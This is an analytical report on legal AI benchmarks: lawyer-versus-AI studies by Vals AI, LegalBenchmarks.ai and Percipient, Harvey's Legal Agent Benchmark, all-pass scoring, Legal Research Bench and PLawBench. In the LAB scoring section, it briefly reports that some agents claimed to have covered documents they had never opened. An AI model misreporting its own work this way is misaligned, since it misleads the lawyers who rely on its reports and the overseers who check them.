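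One redlining question shows why the lawyers did well. Respondents got a marked-up licence agreement with a single new clause on page 11, and had to identify the change and explain its effect. The lawyers found the clause and described it briefly. Vincent AI couldn't tell the new text from the old. Harvey reported the real change along with many that nobody had made. A score that counts only required points doesn't penalize those errors, although a lawyer using the answer would have to check every reported change.

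Some of the product scores may also be too low because of how Vals AI ran the evaluation. The redlining questions were too open-ended for the specialised contract-review features of Harvey and Vincent AI, so Vals AI used their general assistants. On data extraction, it ignored CoCounsel's footnotes, where that product quotes documents verbatim.

### Legal research in October 2025

Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, covered only legal research. It compared lawyers with ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions about U.S. law (210 in some press accounts). Six named law firms, including Paul Weiss and Paul Hastings, supplied the reference answers and citations.

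This time Vals AI used human markers, because it thought that correct answers to research questions varied too much for an automated system. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without being told who had written it, and a third checked any score of zero. They gave up to three points for accuracy, up to three for authoritativeness (the sources) and up to two for appropriateness (fitness to send on). Accuracy made up half of the weighted score.

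The products' weighted scores ranged from 74% to 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. Counsel Stack came first and the lawyers last on all three criteria: accuracy, authoritativeness and appropriateness. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reports accuracy scores of 81% for Counsel Stack, 80% each for Alexi and ChatGPT, 79% for Midpage and 71% for the lawyers. On authoritativeness, the three legal products averaged 76% and ChatGPT scored 70%. Vals AI attributes this difference to the legal products' access to proprietary databases. The lawyers' total implies a weighted average of about 67% on authoritativeness and appropriateness.

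The lawyers did better than the products on four of the ten types of question, and Vals AI thinks their advantage came from context, judgment and comparing the law of several jurisdictions. ChatGPT was more accurate than the average legal product on five types and tied on one. It scored higher on authoritativeness only on questions that needed very recent information, probably because it searches the open web by default while the legal products often search only their own databases.

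Fourteen questions required the law of more than one jurisdiction. Average scores on these were 14 points lower, and ChatGPT was the only participant whose average didn't fall. With so few questions, the size of the drop is uncertain. One of the fourteen questions asked for a survey of all 50 states, and the participants failed in different ways. Counsel Stack timed out, and Alexi gave only an incomplete summary from a secondary source. The lawyers and ChatGPT had the right substance but poor citations.

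Results on individual questions could vary widely, as two of the published examples show. One question was whether California law gives a buyer a remedy when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers understood that this meant a sale of securities and scored 100%. The AI products, some of which took the question to be about real estate, scored between 3% and 80%. The other question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations. The products explained the exceptions in detail and scored 80% to 100%, while the lawyers gave a short answer that cited a weak case and scored 18%.

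Vals AI claims that AI can "far exceed" lawyers where it is strongest. It reports that the products' average score was higher than the lawyer baseline on 75% of the questions. The average margin was 31 points where the products won and nine where the lawyers won. These figures are inconsistent if they all describe the same comparison. If the products won three quarters of the questions by 31 points and lost the rest by nine, they would lead by 21 points overall, but the lead in the reported totals is about seven. With those margins, a seven-point lead would mean that the products won at most 40% of the questions. Vals AI may have calculated the figures over different sets of questions or products. Until it explains them, the overall scores are safer to use than the margins.

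### Whether AI "beat" the lawyers

An answer could earn one or two of the three points, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 80% of the answers were right. An answer with the correct conclusion lost points if it left out material from the reference answer.

A lawyer who answered ten questions correctly but too briefly, getting two out of three points for each, would score 67%. A product that gave eight perfect answers and two completely wrong ones would score 80%. A client who acts on the answers without checking them would be better off with the lawyer, but a supervising lawyer who can spot the two errors might prefer the product.

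Something like this may have happened in the October study. Vals AI reports that the lawyers had fewer zeros than the products and more answers that earned partial credit. Some of the products' zeros came from technical failures rather than legal errors. Counsel Stack returned no answer to four questions, and Midpage returned none to three. The study does not clearly show that the lawyers reached wrong conclusions more often, though many people would take the claim that AI beat them to mean that.

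The lawyers compared less well with the products in the February results, where they had many more zeros on document questions, though Vals AI attributes much of the difference to short answers. For example, when asked whether a contract allowed termination for breach, the lawyers correctly said yes but didn't mention that the other side sometimes had time to fix the problem first. All the products mentioned it. That omission could lead a client to terminate too early, so the lost marks seem fair. It is unclear whether the lawyers didn't know about the cure period or thought they hadn't been asked about it.

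The lawyers had little context for deciding how much to write. They got the same wording as the products and, in the October study, no answers to follow-up questions. A lawyer ordinarily knows who wants the answer and why, or can ask. Vals AI suggests that this missing context may explain why the lawyers' answers were short.

Vals AI set out to measure the average lawyer working without generative AI. In February it used Cognia Law, an outsourcing company, to find "average" independent lawyers with suitable skills. They had two weeks and believed they were doing ordinary client work, which was a good precaution because people who know they are competing with a machine may work differently. In October a U.S. law firm supplied lawyers with legal research experience, who could use any database or other tool that did not rely on generative AI. They also had two weeks and, according to LawNext,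 averaged about 23 minutes per question.

Twenty-three minutes is realistic for a quick question from a colleague, but not for advice on which a client will stake a lot of money. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* points out that the lawyers apparently had no strong incentive to keep digging and no partner sending weak drafts back, and predicts that they would have done much better with both. That is plausible but untested, and the extra work would have widened the lawyers' already large disadvantage in speed and cost. In February, the lawyers averaged about 39 minutes per response on the tasks that every vendor entered, compared with about six minutes for Oliver and under one minute for the other products.

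The result also depended on who wrote and marked the questions. Large law firms wrote the reference answers, so a respondent scored well by covering what those firms thought important. An answer had to include the reference answer's citations to get full marks for authoritativeness. Markers could use their discretion if a reference answer seemed incomplete, which gave some protection to answers that were better than the reference. Vals AI removed clues to an answer's source, such as links to proprietary databases, but the markers may still have recognised the lawyers' answers by their length.

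Neither report gives the number of lawyers who produced the baseline, and a single average hides how much lawyers differ. The studies are decent evidence that the products of 2025 produced fuller answers than ordinary lawyers working quickly and alone. They are not evidence about specialists, supervised teams, or lawyers who use the products themselves, and studying that last group requires a trial with people. Newer scores from Vals AI's Legal Research Bench can't be used to update the comparison because that benchmark has different questions and all-pass scoring.

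### Reliable drafts and useful drafts

LegalBenchmarks.ai, a community project founded by the lawyer Anna Guo, compared lawyers and AI tools on contract drafting in September 2025. According to LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), the project gave 30 tasks to seven legal AI products, six general AI tools, and in-house commercial lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. Practising lawyers contributed the tasks, which ranged from standard clauses to custom terms for unusual deals. Guo and her colleague Mohamed Al Mamari also marked answers for Vals AI's October report.

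The study scored reliability and usefulness separately instead of combining them in a single weighted score, so a draft could pass on reliability but rate poorly on usefulness, or the reverse. HumanSignal, which sells the software the project used for grading, describes the method in *How Legalbenchmarks.ai Built a Domain-Specific AI Benchmark*. Reliability was pass or fail and covered whether a draft followed the instructions, got the facts right and was legally adequate. Usefulness was rated from one to three on each of three qualities: how much editing the draft saved, whether its length was right and how clear it was.

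| Drafts by | Reliable | Usefulness (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, average | 56.7% | 7.53 |
| General AI tools, average | 58.3% | 7.24 |
| Legal AI tools, average | 57.6% | 7.27 |

On these figures, the lawyers were about as reliable as the average tool and slightly more useful. The usefulness gaps are a little larger than they look, because the score is the sum of three ratings of at least one each and so starts at three, not zero. August, a legal product, had the highest usefulness score, 8.13.

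The headlines compared the best tool with the lawyers. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced reliable drafts 73.3% of the time and the best lawyer 70%, a difference of one draft in 30 (22 against 21). The highest of 13 scores is also likely to be partly luck, so the tool might not keep its lead on 30 new tasks. It is fairer to say that the best tools were about as reliable as the best lawyer in the study, and clearly better than the lawyers' average.

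That average may come from very few people. LawNext reports 450 drafts, or 15 per task, which leaves two per task for the lawyers after subtracting one for each of the 13 tools. If two lawyers each did all 30 tasks, the second lawyer must have produced reliable drafts only about 43% of the time. The human score would then depend heavily on which two lawyers took part.

The study also included tasks with a high legal risk, such as drafting a penalty clause that New York courts might not enforce. The legal tools gave explicit warnings in 83% of their drafts and the general tools in 55%, but the lawyers gave none. This could be a serious failure by the lawyers, or they might have thought that the task was to write the clause and that any warning belonged in a separate conversation with the client. It is similarly unclear whether the short answers in Vals AI's studies reflect a failure or a different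 understanding of the task. A test could settle this by telling both the lawyers and the tools to include a covering note.

Other errors are less debatable. One lawyer wrote 9% in a clause that called for a 10% penalty, while every AI tool used the correct figure. In another task, the parties' details were in a screenshot, and only the human draft reproduced them completely.

Two model graders assessed each draft, and legal experts decided the cases where the graders disagreed. This saved a lot of expert time, but a lawyer would see an error that both graders missed only through a spot check.

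### Vendors that stay out

Vals AI's October report did not include the research products that most lawyers use. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis told LawNext that they had not opted in, but did not say why. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the study was not designed for enterprise tools. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* attributes Harvey's absence to timing, because legal research had become relevant to Harvey's product only in June, a month before Vals AI collected the answers.

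Vendors also withdrew products from some tasks in February. LexisNexis withdrew from three after Vals AI had written the report. Harvey withdrew from EDGAR research and vLex from chronologies. This left Oliver as the only product in EDGAR research. Vals AI still called it the best-performing AI tool on that task and suggested that its agent design explained the result, but the score can't support that explanation without another product to compare it with.

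Withdrawals can make a whole market look better than it is. If eight equally good products get scores that differ only by chance and the four lowest withdraw, the published average rises, and "every product beat the lawyers" may become true only because the products that lost to the lawyers have withdrawn. Readers can't correct for this, since a score might be missing because of a bad result, an unsuitable test or a decision never to enter. vLex's withdrawal in October is not proof of a bad score. In February it had allowed Vals AI to publish two results in which its product, Vincent AI, did worse than the lawyers.

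Vals AI lets vendors withdraw because it tests products only with their makers' explicit approval. It also wants to test each product on the work that product was designed for, and says the methods of earlier benchmark reports had caused controversy. Another reason is access, since most legal AI systems are available only to institutional customers such as law firms and outside researchers often can't use them, as Guha, Zhang and colleagues explain in *There is no free benchmark*. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant in each study was also its customer. This gives it some reason to keep vendors happy, but the blind marking in October limits how much that could affect the scores.

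Law firms do have access to legal AI products, but Guha and colleagues argue that they have little reason to share what they learn, because knowing which tool works best gives them an advantage over competitors. Allens, for example, benchmarks several legal products itself but left them out of its published 2025 results. Even LegalBenchmarks.ai identified one product only as a "long-standing enterprise legal-ai platform", so its score doesn't help buyers.

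Under the present rule, a vendor can advertise a good result and withdraw a bad one. Thomson Reuters promotes its February results but has no October score to compare with them. A stricter rule would make vendors commit to publication before they learn their scores. Some would refuse to enter, but the published results would cover every vendor that did enter.

### Percipient's test of general models

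Evaluators can avoid needing vendors' consent by testing general models, which anyone can buy access to. Percipient (2026), which provides document review and other legal services, did this in a study released in June. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI wrote memos, insurance coverage opinions and contract mark-ups, and sorted documents for litigation. Attorneys with an average of more than 25 years' experience designed the tasks and graded the work against detailed rubrics, without knowing which model had produced it.

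Nine of the ten model variants scored within eight points of one another on document review. Gaps were as large as 37 points on insurance coverage analysis, which means working out whether a policy covers a claim. Models set to reason at length before answering did much better than their standard versions on the analytical tasks but only slightly better on document review. Price may therefore matter more than small differences in score to a firm choosing a model for routine review.

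The models scored lower on employment law than on insurance coverage, although Percipient presents insurance coverage as the demanding test in its announcement. Sherman reports in *Frontier AI Models Struggle With Complex Legal Tasks, Benchmarking Study Finds* that the models struggled to average more than 84 points out of 100 on insurance and more than 62 on employment. A wide spread in scores means that a task separates the models well, not that it is hard for all of them.

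The study has no lawyer baseline, so it can't show whether 62 is a bad score. Experienced attorneys can grade harshly. In Ivo's contract comparison, they gave a lawyer from a leading firm less than five out of ten. Percipient's founder, Chad Main, concluded that the models were not quite ready to do certain specialised work consistently. He may be right, but the case would be much stronger if the same graders had also scored an employment lawyer.

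Percipient also has a commercial interest in the result. LawNext's *Percipient Launches Certera.AI, a Blind Head-to-Head Testing Ground for Legal AI* (2026) reports that the company had recently begun selling evaluation data and expert feedback to AI developers. A finding that models still differ widely on work that only senior lawyers can grade is good advertising for that service. Blind grading makes it hard to favour one developer over another, but it doesn't prevent bias in the choice of tasks, and harder tasks better support Percipient's sales pitch.

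On Certera.AI, which Percipient launched in July, verified legal professionals choose between two models' answers without seeing the models' names. It opened with 55 general models and no legal products. Main plans to invite legal AI vendors to connect their products so that they can back up their claims.

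## Tests of agents on whole legal assignments

The company Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) as open source in May 2026. Its assignments resemble those that law firm partners usually give associates. An agent receives a short instruction and a client's file, and must work out which papers matter and produce a finished document such as a memo, a marked-up contract or a court filing. The first version had about 1,250 assignments in 24 practice areas and more than 75,000 grading criteria, or about 60 per assignment.

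The file is meant to contain every document the work requires, and some irrelevant ones. When Vals AI ran LAB, it switched off internet access, so the agents had to rely on the file or their memory for the law. LAB therefore mostly tests whether an agent can find facts scattered across a file and see their legal consequences, and is a much weaker test of whether the agent can find the law.

### A change-of-control review

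In the public task that Grupen and colleagues describe, a fictional buyer wants to acquire Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. Commercial contracts often have a change-of-control clause, which gives the other party rights, such as a right to cancel, if the company gets a new owner. A buyer wants to know about these clauses before the deal closes. The agent gets a data room (a collection of Crestview's documents) with eight material contracts, an annual report, a deferred compensation plan and other papers. It has to find the clauses, assess the risk to the deal, recommend next steps and write a report for the deal team and the board.

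The rubric has 57 criteria on nine legal issues that Harvey planted in the documents. Each issue has four to nine criteria, which cover the facts, the severity of the risk, the money at stake and the recommended action. One of the easier criteria requires the agent to report that the Pinnacle licence stops being exclusive after a change of control. Harder ones require the agent to add up the total financial exposure, build a single timeline of the consents and waivers that the buyer needs, and reconcile contracts that define a change of control differently.

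The agent may have to guess that the report should include a timeline. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* reproduces the instruction for what looks like the same task. The 24-word instruction requests a comprehensive report on change-of-control and assignment clauses, without mentioning a timeline or a total. Harvey deliberately keeps its instructions short, at about 50 words on average, because partners give short instructions too. But a partner could ask for a missing timeline in the second draft, while the agent has only one attempt.

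### How Harvey wrote the criteria

Harvey split real matters into the tasks that a partner would normally delegate. Mercor, a company that supplies expert work to AI developers, says on its *Harvey LAB* page that practising attorneys wrote the rubrics to cover what a supervising partner or client would check. At least some of the documents are artificial. Grupen and colleagues credit their co-author Julio Pereyra with a pipeline for generating documents and scenarios, which helped Harvey produce so many tasks.

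Neither account specifies how many lawyers were involved or whether a second lawyer reviewed each rubric. This gap is important because LAB has about 75,000 criteria. Vals AI's lawyers spent about four hours on each item of Legal Research Bench, and each item has 9.4 criteria on average. At that pace, LAB's criteria would take about 32,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 16 lawyers. Many of them are simple factual checks, which are quicker to write, but it would still be useful to know how much they were reviewed.

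Harvey also keeps a private set of 120 tasks. Vals AI reports that Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from this set and replaced a source document that didn't match its task. If the private rubrics are as long as the public ones, only about one criterion in 420 was unsolvable. Under all-pass scoring, though, one unsolvable criterion makes the whole task unsolvable. If the 17 criteria were in 17 different tasks, a perfect agent could have scored no more than 86%.

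Vals AI also found that the software removed tracked changes from marked-up contracts before the model graders read them, so the graders could not see what an agent had inserted or deleted. Vals AI fixed the fault, and Harvey's public code now includes the fix.

This is a decent argument for open source, but the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi is more guarded on LawSites. He points out that a company with products to sell decided what counts as good legal work in LAB. He also cites another commentator, Houfu Ang, who thinks vendors' open-source projects rarely attract lasting contributions from outside. The correction from Vals AI is one outside contribution to LAB.

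Harvey encourages developers to train on the public rubrics, so Harvey, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis have all reported scores on private tasks. The public set has grown to 1,749 tasks and more than 100,000 criteria, according to Mercor, and now includes contract work for in-house legal teams. Harvey has also added an environment called Firm Knowledge, in which the agent must first find the right matter. *Recursa* (2026), a study of agents that improve with experience, describes Firm Knowledge as an invented law firm with 46 clients, 266 matters and 9,288 files. Each of the environment's 250 tasks requires the agent to search the whole collection, and simple keyword matching isn't enough.

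### The arithmetic of all-pass scoring

LAB uses all-pass scoring. Suppose an agent meets each of $n$ criteria with probability $p$, and that success on one criterion has no bearing on success on the others. Then

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ criteria met}) = p^n$$

If a task has 60 criteria, an agent with a 97% chance of meeting each one passes the task about 16% of the time. With a 99% chance, it passes about 55% of the time. To pass half of its tasks, it would need a 98.9% chance of meeting each criterion, and to pass nine in ten it would need a 99.8% chance.

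Results depend on the length of the rubric as well as the skill of the agent. *APEX-Agents* (2026), which tests agents on assignments in law, investment banking and consulting, has about four criteria per task, while Legal Research Bench has about nine.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | All of 4 | All of 9 | All of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 63% | 5% |
| 97% | 89% | 76% | 16% |
| 99% | 96% | 91% | 55% |

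An all-pass score of 25% on LAB might therefore reflect more reliable work than a score of 60% on a test with short rubrics. The effect also shows up within Legal Research Bench, where Drozdov and colleagues found that models passed 41.8% of questions with six or fewer criteria but only 15.2% of those with 13 or more. Questions with long rubrics may also be harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole difference.

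However, the assumption of independence is badly wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria in Vals AI's run of LAB. If each task had 60 independent criteria, the model would have completed about 10% of the tasks, but it completed 27.1%.

A single mistake can fail several criteria. An agent that never opens the Pinnacle licence will miss the facts, the severity, the exposure and the recommendation for that issue. *Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) draws on 12,510 runs of agents on LAB. Five kinds of error account for about two thirds of the failures: missing facts, wrong numbers and dates, misuse of legal rules, faults in the form of the document, and incomplete coverage. The mix is much the same in all 24 practice areas. Geng and Liu also found that some agents claimed to have covered documents they had never opened.

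Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent meets 99.9% of the criteria on easy tasks and 94.1% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Its average is 97%, but it completes 94% of the easy tasks and 3% of the hard ones, or 48% overall, which is three times what the simple formula predicts. Neither score can replace the other, because an agent with an average of 97% could in principle have any all-pass score from zero, if it missed one or two criteria on every task, to 97%, if it met no criteria on 3% of tasks and every criterion on the rest.

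A small rise in the share of criteria met can produce a large rise in the all-pass score. Geng and Liu added legal checklists, reference material and automatic checks to existing agents without changing the models. The share of criteria met rose by 7 to 14 points, and the number of tasks completed roughly tripled for the two weaker agents, from 14 to 42 and from 47 to 137. Their system has 1,251 written procedures, about one for each LAB task. They kept task facts and rubric text out of these procedures, but the gains could still be smaller on work that doesn't resemble LAB.

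### Scores on different versions of LAB

Harvey's first scores were low. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, reported that Claude Opus 4.7 completed 7.1% of a private set of tasks, GPT-5.5 completed 2.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 0.8%. They concluded that no single model is best at all legal work, because a different model led in each of three groups of practice areas.

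That conclusion is shaky. The percentages are consistent with 120 tasks and two graders. If those numbers are right, GPT-5.5 completed only two or three tasks, and its lead in one of the groups probably depends on them. Grupen and colleagues also found that agents which revised a draft after checking it scored 1.5 points higher on average, a large difference when the best score is 7.1%. But Opus 4.7 was both the strongest model and the one that most visibly corrected itself, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference came from revising and how much from the model.

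LAB-AA, the version that Artificial Analysis runs with three model graders, uses 120 private tasks from Harvey, five in each practice area. A task scores zero if the document contains a material hallucination, which means a claim that the client's file doesn't support and that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* defines the score, which in symbols is

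$$\text{LAB-AA score} = \frac{1}{120}\sum_{t=1}^{120} g_t\,\frac{k_t}{3}$$

Here $k_t$ is the number of graders who found that the document for task $t$ met every criterion, and $g_t$ is 0 if the document has a material hallucination and 1 if not. If a document has no material hallucination and two graders find that it meets every criterion, but a third finds that it fails one, the task counts as two thirds of a pass.

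Astra for Law, a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with a legal search index and instructions for legal research, had the highest score, 20.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra itself scored 15.0% and Meta's Muse Wonder Full 13.1%. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (November 2026) says that Astra for Law earned full credit nearly 40% more often than the runner-up, or on about 25 of the 120 tasks against 18. Each model attempted each task once, and the standard error of a score near 20% is almost four points, so the lead could be partly luck.

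OpenAI also gives scores for Harvey's own version of LAB, where Astra for Law led GPT-6.2 Astra by much less, 16.2% to 14.6%. If those runs used 120 tasks as well, the legal configuration completed only two more. The difference between versions is even larger for some other models:

| Model | LAB-AA | Harvey's version, reported by OpenAI | Harvey's version with changes by Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|
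| Astra for Law | 20.8% | 16.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 14.6% | 16.3% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | – | 23.3% |
| Muse Wonder | 10.0% | – | 23.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 9.4% | – | 18.3% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 9.4% | – | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | – | 5.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second on LAB-AA and twelfth on Vals AI's list. LAB-AA's rule on hallucinations, which Vals AI's version lacks, probably explains much of the gap, since the Muse, Grok and Qwen models in the table had several times as many material hallucinations as GPT-6.2 Astra. The rule can't explain all of the gap, because Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher under the stricter rule.

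The software around the model also differs. According to *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), Artificial Analysis made several changes at launch. It wrote its own instructions for agents and graders, replaced Harvey's tools for producing Word and PowerPoint files with a plain tool for running code, and required the exact file name specified in the task. Harvey's version accepts near matches, but on LAB-AA an agent could fail a task by saving a good report under the wrong name. In Harvey's original software, an agent that filled its context window failed the task, but both Vals AI and Artificial Analysis let it condense earlier material and continue. Vals AI uses GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as graders, while Artificial Analysis uses GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5.

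These changes make it difficult to measure progress by comparing Harvey's 7.1% in May with Vals AI's 27.1% in November. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores from even its own old and new versions. The best evidence of recent improvement comes from OpenAI, which reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 4.6% of the tasks in Harvey's version and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 14.6% under the same conditions. However, OpenAI is reporting on its own models.

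### Legal Research Bench

Vals AI's Legal Research Bench tests much of what LAB leaves out. The agent gets only a question about U.S. law, with no file, and has to find the statutes and cases itself. Of the 413 questions, five are public, 200 are available to developers under licence, and 208 are private. The public leaderboard uses only the private set.

In one experiment, Drozdov and colleagues took away the 13 models' research tools and had them answer from memory in one go. Claude Opus 4.8's all-pass score fell from 42.9% to 8.7%, while its weighted score fell only from 85.4% to 63.0%. A model can apparently remember enough law to make many of the right points, but seldom enough to give a complete answer with accurate sources.

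More searching didn't make models better. Opus 4.8 had the best score with the fewest steps, about 12 per question, while Kimi K2.6 took nearly 100 and passed 15.5%. Models had particular trouble reconciling several authorities, such as conflicting decisions or the laws of different states. They passed 20.4% of the questions that required this and 29.9% of the rest, and the gap remained after Drozdov and colleagues adjusted for the number of criteria.

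In 4.3% of runs, the answer met every criterion but failed the source check. Another 27.2% of runs passed outright, so the check rejected about one in seven of the answers that met every criterion.

Gemini 4 Carbon led the November leaderboard, passing 116 of the 208 private questions (55.77%). Three models tied for second with 115, and the ninth had 103. The standard error is about 3.4 points, or seven questions, so the order at the top means little. The models differ much more in cost. Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Claude Fable 5.1 both passed 115 questions, but Muse cost 59 cents and took about five minutes per question, while Fable cost $23 and took nearly an hour.

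Scores also depend heavily on the area of law. Drozdov and colleagues report that the average score across all 91 models was 48.8% in health law and 15.9% in family law. Only 22 questions cover family law, but the gap is too large to dismiss, so a model's overall rank is of little use to a family lawyer.

Vals AI tested the new version of Astra for Law on 16 November. It passed 112 of the 208 questions (53.8%) but earned 90.9% of the available points. If each question counts equally, and the answers that passed earned all their points, then the 96 that failed earned about 80% on average, which is equivalent to missing roughly two criteria on a typical rubric of nine.

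A lawyer could read the 90.9% as evidence that the product nearly always gives her most of what she needs. Based on the 53.8%, she would be wrong almost half the time if she assumed that an answer was complete.

### The dispute over all-pass scoring

The best reason for all-pass scoring is that omissions are hard to detect. A reviewer can check a figure in a deal report against the contract, but the report won't show her which contracts the agent overlooked. To find them, she has to go through the data room herself, which is the work she wanted to delegate. An agent that misses one serious risk in every third report may save her very little time, even if its weighted score is 95%.

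All-pass scores also separate models with almost the same partial-credit scores. In Vals AI's run of LAB, the eight models that met the most criteria all met between 94.6% and 96.3% of them, but their all-pass scores ranged from 16.3% to 27.1%.

Some of LAB's criteria are matters of opinion. The change-of-control rubric covers the severity of nine risks. Suppose each risk has one severity rating, and a competent lawyer would agree with the rubric's author on any given rating nine times out of ten. If these judgments are independent, she would agree on all nine only 39% of the time. A good report would then fail more often than not on these ratings alone. Nagl notes that even trained human graders read the same criteria differently, so careful drafting can reduce this problem but not remove it.

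The grader's mistakes add up in the same way. If a model grader had an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each criterion that a document met, a flawless document with 60 criteria would pass only 55% of the time. Averaging several graders, as the versions of LAB do, makes the score depend less on any one grader, but the score would still be too low if each grader made such mistakes.

Harvey defends the all-pass rule as the way lawyers review high-stakes work. A report with a gap shouldn't go to the client, but a partner who finds a gap in an associate's draft usually sends it back with comments and doesn't treat it as worthless. On the tasks that Gemini 4 Argon failed in Vals AI's run, it missed an average of about three criteria in 60. Those drafts could have been nearly ready or dangerously incomplete, depending on which criteria they missed, and the all-pass score doesn't show which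 ones those were.

Harvey's announcements don't include a lawyer baseline, which would make the agents' scores much easier to interpret. If experienced associates completed 90% of the tasks on their first attempt, an agent at 27% would be far behind. If the associates completed only 30%, the criteria would be too strict or too debatable to support Harvey's interpretation of the score. A result that low is plausible, given how poorly lawyers scored in some of the outside comparisons.

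There are several ways to soften the rule. Artificial Analysis publishes a near-pass rate, which also counts documents that missed no more than one or two criteria. This reduces the effect of a single debatable criterion, but it treats a missed contract the same as a missing heading. *APEX-Agents* uses only one to ten criteria per task, limited to elements the work needs to be complete. This makes a failure easier to interpret, but the rubric gives less detail about what a good document contains.

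*DeliverBench* (2026), a test of long professional projects, has a more promising design. Most criteria add or subtract between one and ten points, but a few "fatal-gate" criteria carry no points and only catch failures that good work elsewhere should not offset. If the Crestview task were graded this way, missing the loss of exclusivity in the Pinnacle licence could be a fatal failure, while missing the combined timeline could lose a few points. Harvey's lawyers would have to decide which criteria are fatal, and they would sometimes disagree, but they would be arguing about a handful of serious errors per task instead of treating all 57 criteria as equally decisive.

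## Academic benchmarks and the dependence of answers on jurisdiction and date

Universities, AI developers and data companies have also built rubric-graded legal benchmarks and described them in academic papers. They usually release their questions and criteria, so other lawyers can check the work. Some cover Chinese or EU law, which the tests by law firms and vendors mostly leave out. Scores are hard to compare between legal systems because the same question may have a different correct answer in each. A correct answer can also become wrong when the law changes.

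### One question with several right answers

Suppose a careless driver injures a woman, and she asks how long she has to sue. In Florida she would once have had four years. The state's House Bill 837 cut this to two years for claims arising after 24 March 2023. Louisiana moved in the opposite direction. It allowed one year until Act 423 of 2024 raised the period to two years for claims arising after 1 July 2024. Leaving aside exceptions such as tolling, these are the deadlines for two accident dates:

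| Date of accident | Florida | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 1 March 2027 (four years) | 1 March 2024 (one year) |
| 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2026 (two years) | 5 August 2026 (two years) |

If she asks on 1 December 2026, she can still sue over the 2023 accident in Florida, but it is too late in the other three cases, including the newer claim.

A model that applied only the current law would answer "two years" every time. For the 2023 Florida accident, it would answer that the woman's time ran out in March 2025, and she might give up a claim that had three months left. For the 2023 Louisiana accident, it would give the wrong time limit but correctly conclude that she is too late, so it would still earn the point under a criterion that checks only whether the claim has expired.

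The relevant date here is the date of the accident, so giving the model only today's date isn't enough. For other questions, the relevant date could be that of a contract, a dismissal or a court filing.

### PLawBench

*PLawBench* appeared in January 2026 and has 850 questions from 13 scenarios in Chinese legal practice, with about 12,500 criteria. Many of its developers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. They recruited 39 legal experts, who drew on court judgments, consultation records and cases from leading law firms, and spent an average of three hours on each question.

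In the 60 consultation questions, a client tells a muddled story that leaves out or hides important facts. For example, a client may say that he was defrauded when the facts fit the offence of illegal fundraising. Each criterion names a decisive fact that the client did not mention and the model should ask about.

The 750 case-analysis questions, which include a scenario on limitation periods, award points for the conclusion, the facts, the reasoning and the statutes. Reasoning carries the most weight, but a model earns those points only if its steps are in the correct logical order. This penalises a model that guesses the right conclusion, though it could also penalise a lawyer who reaches the same result by a different defensible route.

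The 40 drafting questions ask for court documents such as a complaint or a defence. The model has to work from a disorganised account with irrelevant details, wrong legal terms and unreasonable demands. Some cases involve both an old law and the one that replaced it.

One case-analysis question concerns a couple who divorced on paper but kept living together, and now dispute lottery winnings. A grader gave one answer 76.5 out of 80 points without a rubric and 49 with it. Under the rubric, the conclusion still got full marks, but the answer earned only 5 of the 20 points for statutes.

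The abstract mentions ten models, and so does the version that *PLawBench*'s developers published at a conference in July, but the results table has 24. These are the ten with the highest overall scores:

| Model | Overall | Consultation | Case analysis | Drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.7% | 79.6% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5 | 67.8% | 78.7% | 62.9% | 68.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.5% | 68.9% | 68.0% | 62.3% |
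| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.4% | 70.2% | 65.0% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.9% | 71.0% | 67.6% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 64.8% | 75.8% | 67.2% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 70.3% | 64.1% | 59.7% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 63.9% | 75.0% | 61.8% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 63.2% | 72.1% | 64.1% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-235B (instruct) | 63.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% | 55.8% |

Newer models have replaced most of these, and GPT-5.2's first place was doubtful even then. For the other 23 models, the drafting score is the average of one score for plaintiffs' documents and one for defendants'. GPT-5.2's two scores average 60.8%, but its drafting score is listed as 68.6%. If 60.8% is right, its overall score falls to 67.4% and GPT-5 ranks first.

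The ranking also depends on the weights. Consultation, case analysis and drafting count in the ratio 2:5:3. A single drafting question therefore counts about 11 times as much as a case-analysis question, although the paper says the weights reflect the number of questions in each category. If every question counted equally, Claude Opus 4.5 would come first with 67.8%, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 67.4%.

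In case analysis, the ten models in the table earned 78% to 92% of the points for restating the facts and 64% to 72% for their conclusions, but only 34% to 54% for finding the relevant statutes.

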